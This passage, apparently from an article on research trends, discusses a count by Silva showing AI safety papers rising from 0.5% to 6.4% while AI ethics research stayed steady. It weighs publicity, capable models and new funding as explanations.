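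The effect of public attention is even harder to separate from that of capability, since ChatGPT made AI famous by being capable. Silva's count allows a rough comparison between safety research and research on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Ethics research should also have benefited from the publicity, but its share of papers stayed roughly steady while that of safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, so something besides publicity must have favoured safety. Capable models are a plausible explanation, because 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, which are much easier to make when there is a model to run. New safety funding is another, and it arrived at almost the same time.
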